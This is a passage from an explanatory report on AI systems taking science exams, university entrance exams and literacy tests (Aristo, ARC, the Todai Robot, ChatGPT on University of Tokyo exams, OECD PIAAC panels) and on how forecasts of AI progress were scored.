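Aristo attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Clark and colleagues left out diagrams because they wanted to study language and reasoning, and because programs had made little progress with diagrams. They left out written-answer questions because these often require an explanation and most include a diagram. In 13 years of Grade 8 exams, only 38 of the 482 written-answer questions had no diagram.

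These exclusions remove most of the exam. The New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2023), which pupils took that June, has 45 multiple-choice and 40 open-ended questions. Of the multiple-choice questions, 23 come with a diagram, map, graph or table, which leaves 22 of the kind that Aristo attempted, about a quarter of the exam. A pupil who answered 20 of those correctly and left everything else blank would get 24% of the questions right.

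In the excluded questions, pupils have to plot the solubility of copper sulfate on a graph, complete a food chain from a diagram, and explain why a fall in the number of rabbits could reduce the number of mice.

New York counts a score of 65% on the whole exam as meeting its standards and more than 85% as meeting them with distinction. Clark and colleagues wrote that Aristo would qualify for distinction if the same thresholds applied to their selection of questions. They did not compare Aristo's score with pupils' scores on those questions. GeekWire left out the condition about thresholds in a caption, writing that Aristo had "matched an eighth-grader's ability to pass a science test". GeekWire did mention in the article that the researchers still wanted to extend the program to diagrams and essay questions.

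Textbook Question Answering, a benchmark that AI2 and University of Washington researchers released in 2017, does include diagrams. The system receives the text and pictures of a middle-school science lesson and answers multiple-choice questions about it. This is closer to Allen's original idea than the New York exams are, because the system can refer to the lesson and some questions require it to use a diagram.

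### The AI2 Reasoning Challenge

Aristo's developers also wanted a larger test that search could not solve. In 2018 they released the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, with 7,787 questions from American science exams for Grades 3 to 9, including New York's for Grades 4 and 8. The harder part, ARC-Challenge, contains the questions that both the search solver and the statistical solver got wrong. The rest make up ARC-Easy.

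This choice puts methods that resemble those two solvers at a disadvantage. TupleInference scored 57.7% on ARC-Easy but only 23.7% on ARC-Challenge, slightly below guessing. The full Aristo system scored 87.0% on ARC-Easy and 64.3% on ARC-Challenge. AristoRoBERTa alone did marginally better on ARC-Challenge, with 64.6%.

General language models have since answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so the benchmark is saturated. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC-Challenge with 25 solved examples in the prompt. In July 2024 Meta reported 96.9% for Llama 3 405B, or about 36 mistakes in 1,172 questions. Neither model was built for science exams or needed Aristo's separate solvers. The questions had been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data and raised their scores.

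The ARC-AGI benchmark, which often appears in news about AI, is unrelated to these scores. Its "ARC" stands for "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus", and it consists of visual puzzles, with no science questions or reading passages.

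## The Todai Robot: the University of Tokyo entrance exam

Aristo attempted only part of each science exam. In 2011, by contrast, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo set out to build a program that could take an entire university entrance exam, including the essays, and win a place at the University of Tokyo (Todai). The program became known as the Todai Robot, although it was only software.

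### Targets for 2016 and 2021

Applicants to the University of Tokyo take two exams. In 2013, the first was the National Center Test, a multiple-choice exam used by universities across Japan, and the second was the university's own written exam. NII Today's *人工頭脳プロジェクト「ロボットは東大に入れるか。」* (2013), an issue of the institute's magazine about the project, gives two targets: a high score, which it does not define, on the Center Test by 2016, and a pass in the University of Tokyo's exam by 2021.

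Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's leaders, explained the choice of exam by comparing it with shogi, or Japanese chess. Becoming a top shogi professional is much harder for people than getting into the University of Tokyo, but the exam is harder for computers because its rules are less clear. Miyao thought an elementary school exam would be harder still. For example, pupils might be asked how many days a factory needs to build twelve cars if it builds three a day. A program with no concept of a car or a factory cannot easily work out which calculation to do. Ernest Davis later objected to the Aristo team's choice of exams on similar grounds.

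The project's director, the mathematician Noriko Arai, did not present the targets as forecasts. She thought that artificial intelligence researchers should combine their separate specialities about once every 30 years to find out how far current technology could go, and leave the rest for the next attempt. She also chose to work with little data, against the international trend. Twenty years of past entrance exams make a very small collection. She argued that accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so learning from examples requires enormous collections, which Japanese universities and institutes could hardly gather on their own.

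China had a similar project for the Gaokao, which Clark and colleagues describe as smaller than the Japanese one. *From LSAT* (2021) objects that the questions in such projects depend heavily on specialised knowledge, such as physics formulas and quotations in Classical Chinese, and neglect general reasoning.

### A separate program for each subject

Universities and companies could enter a program for any subject, and the best result in each subject counted as the Todai Robot's.

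The maths program worked in two stages. It first translated the question into a formal statement, and then an algebra program from the electronics company Fujitsu solved it. Suppose the question asks for which values of *a* the equation *x*² + *ax* + 1 = 0 has a real solution. The formal version is

there is a real number *x* such that *x*² + *ax* + 1 = 0

and the algebra program reduces this to *a*² ≥ 4. Hirokazu Anai of Fujitsu said that such programs could solve nearly all entrance exam problems if someone set up the equations the way the examiner intended. The difficulty was getting from the text and diagrams to the equations.

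In physics the team used a simulator instead of algebra. For a question about a weight on a spring, the program recreated the situation, measured what happened and chose the option closest to the result. This approach suited mechanics and electricity better than waves and heat, which are more complicated to simulate.

World history looks easy for a computer with a textbook in its memory, but the exam rarely uses the textbook's wording. The program therefore needed textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the source says that people used to date the start of the Kamakura shogunate, a military government, to 1192, but that most now accept 1185. The statement to check is that the shogunate was founded in Japan in the 12th century. The program has to do three things:

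1. Work out from the grammar what happened and when.
2. Add the facts that 1185 is in the 12th century and that the shogunate was in Japan.
3. Recognise that "established" and "founded" mean the same thing here.

In 2013 the best entailment programs answered just over half of the Center Test's knowledge questions correctly. Researchers also tried turning statements into quiz questions. For example, a claim about who founded something becomes the question "Who founded it?", and the program compares its answer with the name in the claim. According to NII (2015), entailment and this kind of question answering were the main methods for the world history exam.

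To fill in a missing line in an English conversation, the program estimated what each speaker was doing, such as stating, agreeing or evaluating, and whether the tone was positive or negative. According to NTT, the telecommunications company that helped build it, the program chose the line that made the sequence most natural and the tone most consistent. It could do this without working out what the conversation was about.

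### How the deviation value works

Japanese schools usually judge exam results by the deviation value, which compares a score with everyone else's:

deviation value = 50 + 10 × (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. An average score gives a deviation value of 50, and every standard deviation above the average adds 10.

In 2015 the Todai Robot took a mock Center Test from the education company Benesse. It scored 76 out of 100 in world history, where the mean was 45.9. The published results imply a standard deviation of about 18.2, so the deviation value is

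50 + 10 × (76 − 45.9) ÷ 18.2 = 66.5

In Japanese it scored 90 out of 200 against a mean of 105.4. With a standard deviation of about 31.4, that gives

50 + 10 × (90 − 105.4) ÷ 31.4 = 45.1

If the scores follow a bell curve, a deviation value of 66.5 is higher than that of about 95% of candidates, and 45.1 is higher than that of about 31%. Like a percentile, a deviation value depends on who else took the exam.

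### The 2016 mock exams

NII's announcement *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016) reports the following year's results, with deviation values of at least 50 on six exam papers.

| Paper (maximum) | Mean, 2016 | Todai Robot, 2016 | Deviation value, 2016 | Deviation value, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 96.8 | 96 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| Maths IA (100) | 54.4 | 70 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Maths IIB (100) | 46.5 | 59 | 55.5 | 65.8 |
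| English, written (200) | 92.9 | 95 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| English, listening (50) | 26.3 | 14 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Physics (100) | 45.8 | 62 | 59.0 | 46.5 |
| Japanese history (100) | 47.3 | 52 | 52.9 | 54.8 |
| World history (100) | 44.8 | 77 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Total (950) | 437.8 | 525 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

The robot's total score rose by 14 points from 2015, but its deviation value fell slightly because the candidates' mean rose by 21 points. A deviation value of 57.1 is higher than that of roughly three in four candidates. Benesse estimated that this result gave the robot at least an 80% chance of admission to some course at 512 of 584 private universities, but at only 23 of 172 public ones. It was still far below the level needed for the University of Tokyo, the most prestigious public university.

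People had also helped with some papers. In maths, they corrected the program's formal version of a question when its dictionary lacked a word or it resolved an ambiguity wrongly. Without this help, it would have scored 43 on each maths paper, and its total would have been 482. In physics, people translated the questions into formal language, as they had in Project Halo. With the lower maths scores and no marks for physics, the total would have been 420, below the mean.

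The Todai Robot also took written mock exams modelled on the University of Tokyo's own. In maths for science applicants, it completely solved four of the six problems, this time without human help at any stage, and scored 80 out of 120, against a mean of 30.8. Its deviation value was 76.2, up from 44.3 the year before according to NII (2016), even though it was compared with students preparing for the University of Tokyo. The second target no longer looked unrealistic, at least in maths.

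On the world history questions that required written answers, the program scored 16 out of 60, just above the students' mean of 14.5. It did best on the questions with one-word answers. On the long essay, of up to 540 characters, it scored 3 out of 20, compared with the students' mean of 4.6.

Whether the project met its first target depends on what counts as a high score. The Todai Robot scored above average on a mock exam, but it had human help and got only 525 of the 950 marks (55%).

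### Arai's explanation and the Reading Skill Test

In November 2016 the team said it would suspend the mock exams and work instead on industrial uses and on helping with children's education, according to a news report carried by Glocal Khabar. Clark and colleagues cite a report that the project had ended, partly because it was hard to build a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Some researchers continued with individual subjects, but the institute no longer tried to get its program into the University of Tokyo by 2021.

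Ryuichiro Higashinaka of NTT, who worked on the English test, reports in *英語問題への挑戦から分かった技術的課題* (2017), an article on the technical problems, that the program scored 95 out of 200 in English in both 2014 and 2016. The 2016 version was better at questions about single sentences, but the team had made no progress on those that required reading several sentences or a long passage, even with neural networks. Higashinaka blamed a shortage of training data and the unsolved problem of how a program should represent the meaning of a text.

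Arai said that her program beat most high-school students even though it did not understand meaning and they were supposed to. In *AIが大学入試を突破する時代に求められる人材育成*, slides from October 2016 on education in an age when machines pass entrance exams, she argued that this was because many pupils could not read their textbooks properly and answered questions much as her program did.

To test this, Arai and her colleagues gave about 1,200 pupils an early version of the Reading Skill Test, which used short passages, mostly from school textbooks. In one passage, from a high-school biology book, pupils read that the enzyme amylase breaks down starch, which is made of linked glucose, but not cellulose, which is also made of glucose but has a different shape. They had to complete the sentence "Cellulose differs in shape from ____."

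| Answer | Municipal middle schools | Selective middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starch (correct) | 9% | 27% | 33% |
| Amylase | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Glucose | 53% | 27% | 8% |
| Enzyme | 9% | 0% | 2% |

The high school was among the best in its district, and almost all its pupils continued their education. Even there, most chose amylase. Pupils did much better on a sentence about how Germany came to invade Poland in 1939. Asked which country had invaded Poland, 75% of municipal school pupils and 98% of high school pupils answered correctly.

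The biology question shows that many pupils could not follow one complicated sentence, but it does not show how they chose their answers. The middle-school pupils may also never have heard of amylase or cellulose. Arai warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions and planned to test another 15,000 people. She still recommended that schools teach accurate reading in every subject before attempting more ambitious reforms. She predicted that otherwise Japan would have both a labour shortage and unemployment by 2030.

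### 185 out of 200 in English

The English team continued its work and soon raised its scores with pretrained language models. In *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*, NII and NTT report that their program scored 185 out of 200 on the actual 2019 Center Test, a deviation value of 64.1. The program relied mainly on XLNet, a language model similar to BERT. XLNet used in the ordinary way scored 154, already far above the 95 scored on the 2016 mock exam.

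The other 31 points came from methods the team developed for particular types of question. In one type, test-takers must remove the sentence that does not belong in a short text. XLNet had few examples to learn from and answered only 6 of 15 such questions correctly. The team automatically made more examples by changing the order of sentences in ordinary texts. After training on these, XLNet answered all 15 correctly. On a larger collection of questions, its accuracy rose from 60% to 86%.

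Another type of question requires choosing the best title for each paragraph. All the titles have to be right, so guessing succeeds only about 4% of the time. The team's program measured how similar each title was to each paragraph and chose the best overall combination. It used dictionaries for pronunciation questions, so part of the score of 185 did not measure reading. Leaflets, charts and everyday conversations remained difficult.

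In *XLNetを用いたセンター試験英語不要文除去問題の解答とその分析*, Miho Sakamoto and Takuya Matsuzaki examined which words XLNet relied on to find the unnecessary sentence in a passage. Deleting the keywords that people considered important did not lower the model's accuracy. But when they searched for the words whose removal affected the model most, they found that masking only a few words related to the topic could make it far less confident of the right answer. The model may therefore often have found the unnecessary sentence by its topic, without following the argument.

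Arai was right that exam papers alone supplied too little data for learning from examples. But with pretraining, most of the data could come from elsewhere, and by 2019 her colleagues could start from a model that others had already trained.

### ChatGPT takes the exam, 2024 to 2026

The 2021 deadline passed without a serious attempt. In 2024 LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that advises businesses on introducing AI, began giving Japan's entrance exams to ChatGPT. By then, the Common Test had replaced the Center Test. The percentages in the table are for the subjects usually chosen by applicants to one of the University of Tokyo's humanities programmes. They come from Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*, and the other results come from its *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*.

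| Year | Common Test | Model on the University of Tokyo exam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | GPT-4 | Failed |
| 2025 | 91% | o1 | Passed |
| 2026 | 97% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Passed, above the best successful applicants |

ReseMom (2025), a Japanese education site, likewise reported a score above 90% on the 2025 Common Test, 24.4 points higher than the year before. In 2026, ChatGPT scored 97% across the 15 subjects LifePrompt tried, with full marks in nine and no access to search engines. Its lowest mark was 90%, in Japanese, a subject in which the Todai Robot scored 48% on its 2016 mock exam.

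GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 in science on the University of Tokyo's exam and the Common Test combined. The best successful applicant to the university's most competitive programme, which leads to medicine, scored 453. In humanities, the model scored 452, against 434 for the best successful applicant. It also beat the top scores in law and medicine at Kyoto University.

Accounts differ on when ChatGPT first passed. A company official quoted in Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) says it did not reach the passing range "last year", which would rule out a pass in 2025. But the official adds that reaching the top score took only two years, which suggests that "last year" meant the failure in 2024. The 2025 result was uneven, with only 38 points out of 120 in science maths, where the 2026 model got all 120. If ChatGPT did pass in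 2025, it did so four years after the project's deadline and nine years after the project gave up, much sooner than the next attempt would have come on Arai's 30-year cycle.

In world history, GPT-5.2 earned only 25% of the marks. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the graders found knowledge but weak logical connections in its answers, and that some answers lost marks for being too long. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the same paper. It is unclear how poor a score of 25% would be for a person. On the 2016 written mock exam, the average student scored 24% and the Todai Robot 27%, but the questions and markers were different.

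Teachers from Kawai Juku, a large chain of preparatory schools, marked the written answers. They compared the answers with those of the previous year, so they probably knew that a machine had written them. The university's own examiners might have been stricter. The choice of markers matters more for humanities, where the lead was only 18 points and many marks depend on judging an essay, than for science, where the lead was 50 points and the model had full marks in maths. LifePrompt also has a commercial interest in impressive results.

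The questions were a better test than most public benchmarks. The university had written them for that year's applicants, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, although past papers probably were. LifePrompt supplied the questions as images, and nobody translated them into formal language as the Todai Robot's helpers had. Another test may independently support the result. According to the careers site AcademicJobs, the preparatory-school company Nagase tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the University of Tokyo's 2026 written exam, and all scored above 80%.

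## The OECD literacy test: expert predictions for 2026

The Todai Robot's developers set targets for a program they meant to build themselves. In 2016 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs international tests of skills, instead showed eleven computer scientists the questions from its reading test for adults and asked which ones a computer could answer. Three of the eleven also predicted which ones a computer would be able to answer in 2026. In 2021 a second panel predicted that computers would be able to solve the whole test in 2026.

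### Job postings, e-mails and bar charts

The reading test is part of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, also called PIAAC after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. About 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies took part in its first cycle between 2011 and 2018. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes the test and both panels.

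The texts are the kinds that adults come across at work and at home, such as job postings, web pages, newspaper articles and e-mails. Some are prose, while others are charts, lists or maps. A question may involve several texts. People answer by clicking an option, typing a short answer or highlighting words in the text.

The OECD places questions and people on the same 500-point scale, which it divides into six levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. A person in the middle of a level has about a 67% chance of correctly answering a question at that level. For example, someone in the middle of Level 2 can correctly answer 92% of Level 1 questions but 26% of Level 3 questions.

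At Level 1 and below, readers usually have to find a single piece of information in a short text. One Level 2 question comes with a short newspaper article about finance and two bar charts, which rank ten countries on two different indicators. The reader has to name two countries whose values on one of the indicators fall within a certain range. This takes three steps:

1. Use the titles to choose the right chart.
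2. Find the bars that fall within the range.
3. See which countries they belong to.

The reader can ignore the article altogether.

At Level 4, the texts are long and complex, and wrong answers can stand out as much as the right one. Readers have to make complex inferences, draw on background knowledge or interpret subtle claims about evidence. In an invented example, readers might get two long articles about a new speed limit and have to identify which argument in the first is undermined by the accident figures in the second. Neither article would state the answer, and several of the arguments might mention accidents.

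### Five yes votes out of eleven

The eleven computer scientists consulted in 2016 worked in fields such as language processing, common-sense knowledge and computer vision. They met for two days and voted yes, no or maybe on whether a computer could answer each of the 57 literacy questions. They ran no programs and had to assume that a research team would have one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test.

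Six of the earlier experts returned in 2021, and five new ones joined. This time they rated each question online, on a scale from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") through 50% ("Maybe") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"), and then discussed the results for four hours. They could change their ratings after the discussion, but none did. To compare the two panels, the OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as yes and ratings of 0% and 25% as no.

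The OECD then left out everyone who had answered "maybe" or "don't know" and went with the majority of the rest. Suppose that five experts say yes to a question, three say no and three say maybe:

share of yes votes = 5 ÷ (5 + 3) = 62.5%

The question counts as solvable, although only five of the eleven experts (45%) said yes. The OECD also tried counting each "maybe" as half a yes, which in this example gives (5 + 1.5) ÷ 11 = 59%, so the question would still count as solvable.

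The result for the whole test is

solvable questions ÷ questions on which one side had a majority

In 2021 the vote was tied on three questions, which left 54. The published percentages for each level imply that 43 of these, or 80%, were solvable. If the three ties had counted as failures, the result would have been 75%.

### From 55% to 80%

The table shows the share of questions each panel considered solvable and the share an average adult would be expected to answer correctly.

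| Level of question | Number of questions | 2016 panel | 2021 panel | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| 4 and 5 | 12 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| All | 57 | 55% | 80% | 50% |

In 2016 the experts placed computers only slightly above the average adult. In 2021 they placed them between adults at Level 3, who would get 67% of the whole test right, and adults at Level 4, who would get 86%. Only about one adult in ten scores above Level 3. The OECD's *Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* found that average literacy scores in member countries fell slightly over the past decade.

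The OECD attributes the panel's higher ratings to the pretrained language models that appeared from 2018. Ratings rose most on the hardest questions, from 20% to 70%, but the 2021 figure comes from only ten questions on which the panel reached a majority.

The change in panel membership could also have raised the result, since only six people served on both panels. The OECD repeated the count using only those six experts' votes, and the share of questions rated solvable rose even more, from 48% to 85%. But a handful of experts is a small sample. When the OECD compared the average ratings of the two full panels, the *p*-value was 0.08, meaning that chance would produce a rise at least this large about 8% of the time if the two groups' opinions did not really differ.

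Nobody built the systems the experts had in mind, so their ratings can't be checked directly. In 2017, the best network that Lai and colleagues tried on RACE's school exam questions scored only 44.1%, even after training on similar questions. The tests differ, but this score makes the 2016 panel's 55% look generous.

### Two forecasts for the same year

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, the OECD's report on its 2016 panel, includes forecasts for 2026 by three members: Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser. The group included at least one well-known sceptic, Davis, who had already objected to the Aristo team's use of school exams. The OECD asked what machines would be able to do by a set year, whereas a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers asked when machines would reach various milestones.

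The three experts expected computers to be able to answer 91% of the Level 3 questions and 80% of those at Level 4 and above in 2026. These were bold predictions, given that the full panel had just put the 2016 figures at 48% and 20%. With only three people voting, two were enough for a majority, and one was enough if the other two said maybe.

By 2021, halfway to the target year, the second panel's ratings had risen by 20 of the predicted 43 points at Level 3 and by 50 of the predicted 60 points at the higher levels. All eleven members of that panel then rated the questions again for 2026, and this time the majority said yes to every question. The OECD had asked for a five-year forecast because researchers often have to predict their own results three to five years ahead when they apply for grants.

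The published result of 100% means only that yes votes outnumbered no votes on every question, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the experts expected computers to make. If every expert gave every question a rating of 75%, for example, each rating would count as a yes and the result would be 100%. But if the experts meant that a computer had a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, they would expect it to get only about 43 of the 57 right (57 × 0.75).

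The comparison with adults has the same problem. An adult's 50% is an estimated rate of correct answers, based on test results, while the panel's 80% is the share of questions on which most voters leaned towards yes.

### Why Vasile Rus lowered his ratings

The results for the whole panel also don't show how much its members disagreed. In 2021 the most pessimistic expert thought computers could answer 46% of the questions and the most optimistic thought they could answer all of them, counting only the questions on which each expert voted yes or no. On an average question, 78% of those who voted yes or no were on the same side. About a fifth of all the answers were "maybe" or "don't know", so they did not count.

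The OECD found that much of this disagreement arose because the experts had different systems in mind. Some considered each question separately and gave high ratings, because they thought a program could find many of the answers by looking for text that resembled the question, as the SQuAD systems often did. Others gave lower ratings because they imagined a single program that could handle the whole test and any similar question, and they thought it would have to interpret what the text meant.

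The panel split evenly on the Level 2 question with the bar charts. The optimists argued that developers could train a system on enough similar charts within the one year and $1 million allowed. The pessimists said that no general system could yet answer questions about text, graphs and images, and that building one would take breakthroughs the budget could not fund. The two sides were talking about different systems, so they could both have been right.

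Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, was the only one of the six returning experts whose literacy ratings fell between 2016 and 2021. In the discussion, he attributed the drop to a higher standard rather than a decline in the technology. In 2021 he had judged existing techniques against a more general system that could perform reading tasks as flexibly as a person.

The effect was even larger in the numeracy part of the survey, where Rus's average rating fell from 70% to 2%. The share of numeracy questions that the full panel considered solvable fell by 14 percentage points over the same five years. The OECD called this decline implausible and suggested that the experts had interpreted the task differently or had been too optimistic in 2016. Differences in interpretation may also have made the rise in literacy look larger or smaller than it was.

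Most members of the literacy panel thought that systems trained on enough similar questions could solve most of the test but would have no practical use beyond it. They also agreed that no system could yet handle the entire test as well as a person with high literacy skills. Someone who saw only the 80% figure would probably not realize that the experts had such serious reservations.

*From PISA to AI*, a post about the project, reports that the OECD released a trial version of a broader measure, its AI Capability Indicators, in June 2025. The indicators cover nine areas, including language, each with a five-level scale that runs up to full human equivalence. The top level for language is close to the standard that Rus had applied. However, a system's level does not show how many PIAAC questions it could answer, so the indicators cannot determine whether the forecasts for 2026 were correct.

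### Language models on PISA reading questions

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model's results on PIAAC's literacy questions. The closest evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. The two tests define reading in almost the same words, as understanding, using, evaluating and engaging with written texts.

The OECD itself tested two of OpenAI's models on PISA questions. Its web page *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions and GPT-4 solved 85%. Both did better than the average student, according to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023). But in mathematics, GPT-4 solved 40% of the questions, while students solved 51%.

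Newer models have done better still on a small selection of the questions. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) used 14 reading questions from PISA 2018, in the official translations into 43 languages. In one question, a user of an online forum asks whether it is safe to give aspirin to a chicken, and the test-taker has to decide which of five replies are relevant to her problem. The replies include one from a vet, an advertisement, and one asking how to tell whether a chicken is ill.

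They ran each question five times in each language, at five settings that either changed how much the model reasoned before answering or repeated the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 95.0% of the reading questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models answered 98.0%. These averages include settings with little or no reasoning. The models would probably have scored higher with the most reasoning, because it raised GPT-5.1's combined score in reading and mathematics from 78.9% to 95.7%.

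The number of runs makes these scores look more precise than they are. Every run used the same 14 questions, so one question that a model always got wrong would lower its score by seven points. The OECD had also published the questions, so they may have been in the models' training data.

The scores are also difficult to apply to PIAAC because Sapenov and Savelka used only multiple-choice questions and left out any that needed an image, while PIAAC includes charts and asks people to type or highlight some of their answers. The experts disagreed about charts in 2021, but charts are probably much less of an obstacle now. ChatGPT, for example, passed the University of Tokyo's 2026 exam with the questions supplied as images.

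The evidence suggests that the 2016 forecast was about right or slightly too cautious. GPT-4 answered 85% of PISA's reading questions correctly in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the best models made few mistakes on the questions that researchers could test. However, the levels of the two tests are not equivalent, so these scores cannot confirm the forecast figures of 91% and 80%.

The 2021 forecast is harder to judge. At the rates Sapenov and Savelka measured, a model would get about three of PIAAC's 57 questions wrong (at 95% accuracy) or about one (at 98%). That would be an excellent result, but the model would still not have solved every question. However, the panel was rating systems that developers had spent up to a year adapting to the test, whereas GPT-5.1 and Claude answered the PISA questions without such preparation. A few mistakes by an unprepared model would therefore not prove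 the panel wrong.

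## Forecasts that were scored: the 2016 survey and later tournaments

Another set of forecasts from 2016 is easier to judge than the OECD experts' because two writers graded it in 2023. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. About one in five replied, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the forecasts of these 352 researchers.

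### Three tasks out of 32

Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Three of the tasks depend on reading and answering questions:

- Factoid questions. A machine had to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid questions "posed in natural language", and do so "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)". It also had to have "found the answers on the internet". One example was how many species of lizard live in Great Britain.
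- Open-ended questions. The wording was nearly the same, but the questions were "factual but open ended". One example was what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave.
- A history essay. A machine had to produce a piece of high-school history homework good enough to earn top marks, and plagiarism software must not flag it. The example was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.

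The first two require a machine to find and read suitable web pages. The essay tests reading only indirectly, since a program could write it from what it learned in training.

The researchers predicted when each task would become "feasible". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, defines a task as feasible once a leading, well-funded laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before any machine has done it.

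Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years. The other half received three dates (10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and filled in the probabilities. The first three columns of figures below show the first group's median answers, and the fourth shows the second group's median answer.

| Task | 10% chance | Even chance | 90% chance | Chance by 2026 | Combined forecast |
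|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | 50% | 2023 |
| Open-ended questions | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 50% | 2026 |
| History essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | 25% | 2026 |

The two groups agreed about open-ended questions but not about the essay. The first group gave a good essay a 50% chance by 2023, while the second group's median did not reach 50% until 2036. The survey's organisers had divided the respondents at random, so the 13-year difference probably came mostly from the form of the question. Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, so only 42 people considered the essay.

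To combine the forecasts, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every future year. They then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. If one researcher gives an 80% chance that machines will be able to do a task within ten years and another gives 20%, the average is 50% and the combined forecast is ten years, although neither researcher put the chance at 50%.

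Individual researchers did disagree this much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a follow-up survey, includes the 2016 answers of four people who named a year for the essay. Their dates for an even chance of success ranged from one to ten years ahead.

### When machines could do them

Levermore (2023) went through all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that machines had managed ten, including both kinds of question but not the essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that machines had managed both kinds of question in 2022 and the essay in 2023, though he called such dating "hard and subjective".

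Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, with five of the tasks, evidently including the two kinds of question. But the first version of ChatGPT could not search the web, so it had not "found the answers on the internet" as the wording requires. A strict judge would have waited only a few months longer for a chatbot that could search, such as the one Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It is less certain that these chatbots beat experts who also had the internet, since answers from early versions often contained invented facts.

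The essay task was harder to judge. Levermore counted only results that were public when he wrote. Around that time, a history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay on the whaling question 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. GPT-4 came out two weeks after Levermore published his verdicts. He thought the model met the standard, but he had not looked closely and did not change his scoring.

Alexander was impressed that the researchers had predicted 2023 for the essay, which he called "exactly right", but he was using the first group's answer. The combined forecast of 2026 was three years too late, and the second group's forecast of 2036 was 13 years too late. The combined forecast was also about four years too late for open-ended questions and one year too late for factoid questions.

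### How Levermore scored the forecasts

A forecast of 50% is never simply right or wrong, so Levermore used the Brier score, a standard measure of how close a set of probabilities came to what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday and a 30% chance on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. Monday's forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Tuesday's scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the average is 0.065. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

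Levermore gave the 2016 forecasts a score of 0.21. He first published 0.19 but changed it two days later after reconsidering two tasks that involved games.

He used only the first group's answers, because the second group's earliest date, 2026, had not arrived. Since "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to build the system, he took the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey and compared them with what machines could do after 6.5 years. He did not estimate probabilities between the three that the researchers had dated. If they gave a 10% chance by 2018 and an even chance by 2023, he counted the forecast as 10%. Applied to the three reading tasks, his method gives these scores:

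| Task | Probability counted | Levermore's verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 50% | Done | 0.25 |
| Open-ended questions | 10% | Done | 0.81 |
| History essay | 10% | Not done | 0.01 |

The average is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The researchers' good overall score therefore came from other tasks, mainly ones they correctly expected machines not to manage soon.

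If Levermore had decided that ChatGPT could write the essay, the score for that task would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the score for all 32 tasks would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24. He acknowledged that his verdicts were partly subjective and gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks that machines could do. He also warned that laboratories might have kept some results private, and that his rounding made the forecasts look more cautious than they were.

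To test whether the researchers had generally been too optimistic or too pessimistic, Levermore shifted all their dates. Their score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Both are worse than their actual score of 0.21, so their overall sense of the pace was about right.

The researchers were less accurate about which tasks would come first. Someone who knew that machines would manage ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could have given every task a probability of 31% and also scored 0.21. Levermore's own comparison is more favourable to the researchers, because the score rose to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random. But the shuffled forecasts kept the researchers' low probabilities, which raise the score sharply when they are assigned to tasks that machines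 have managed.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

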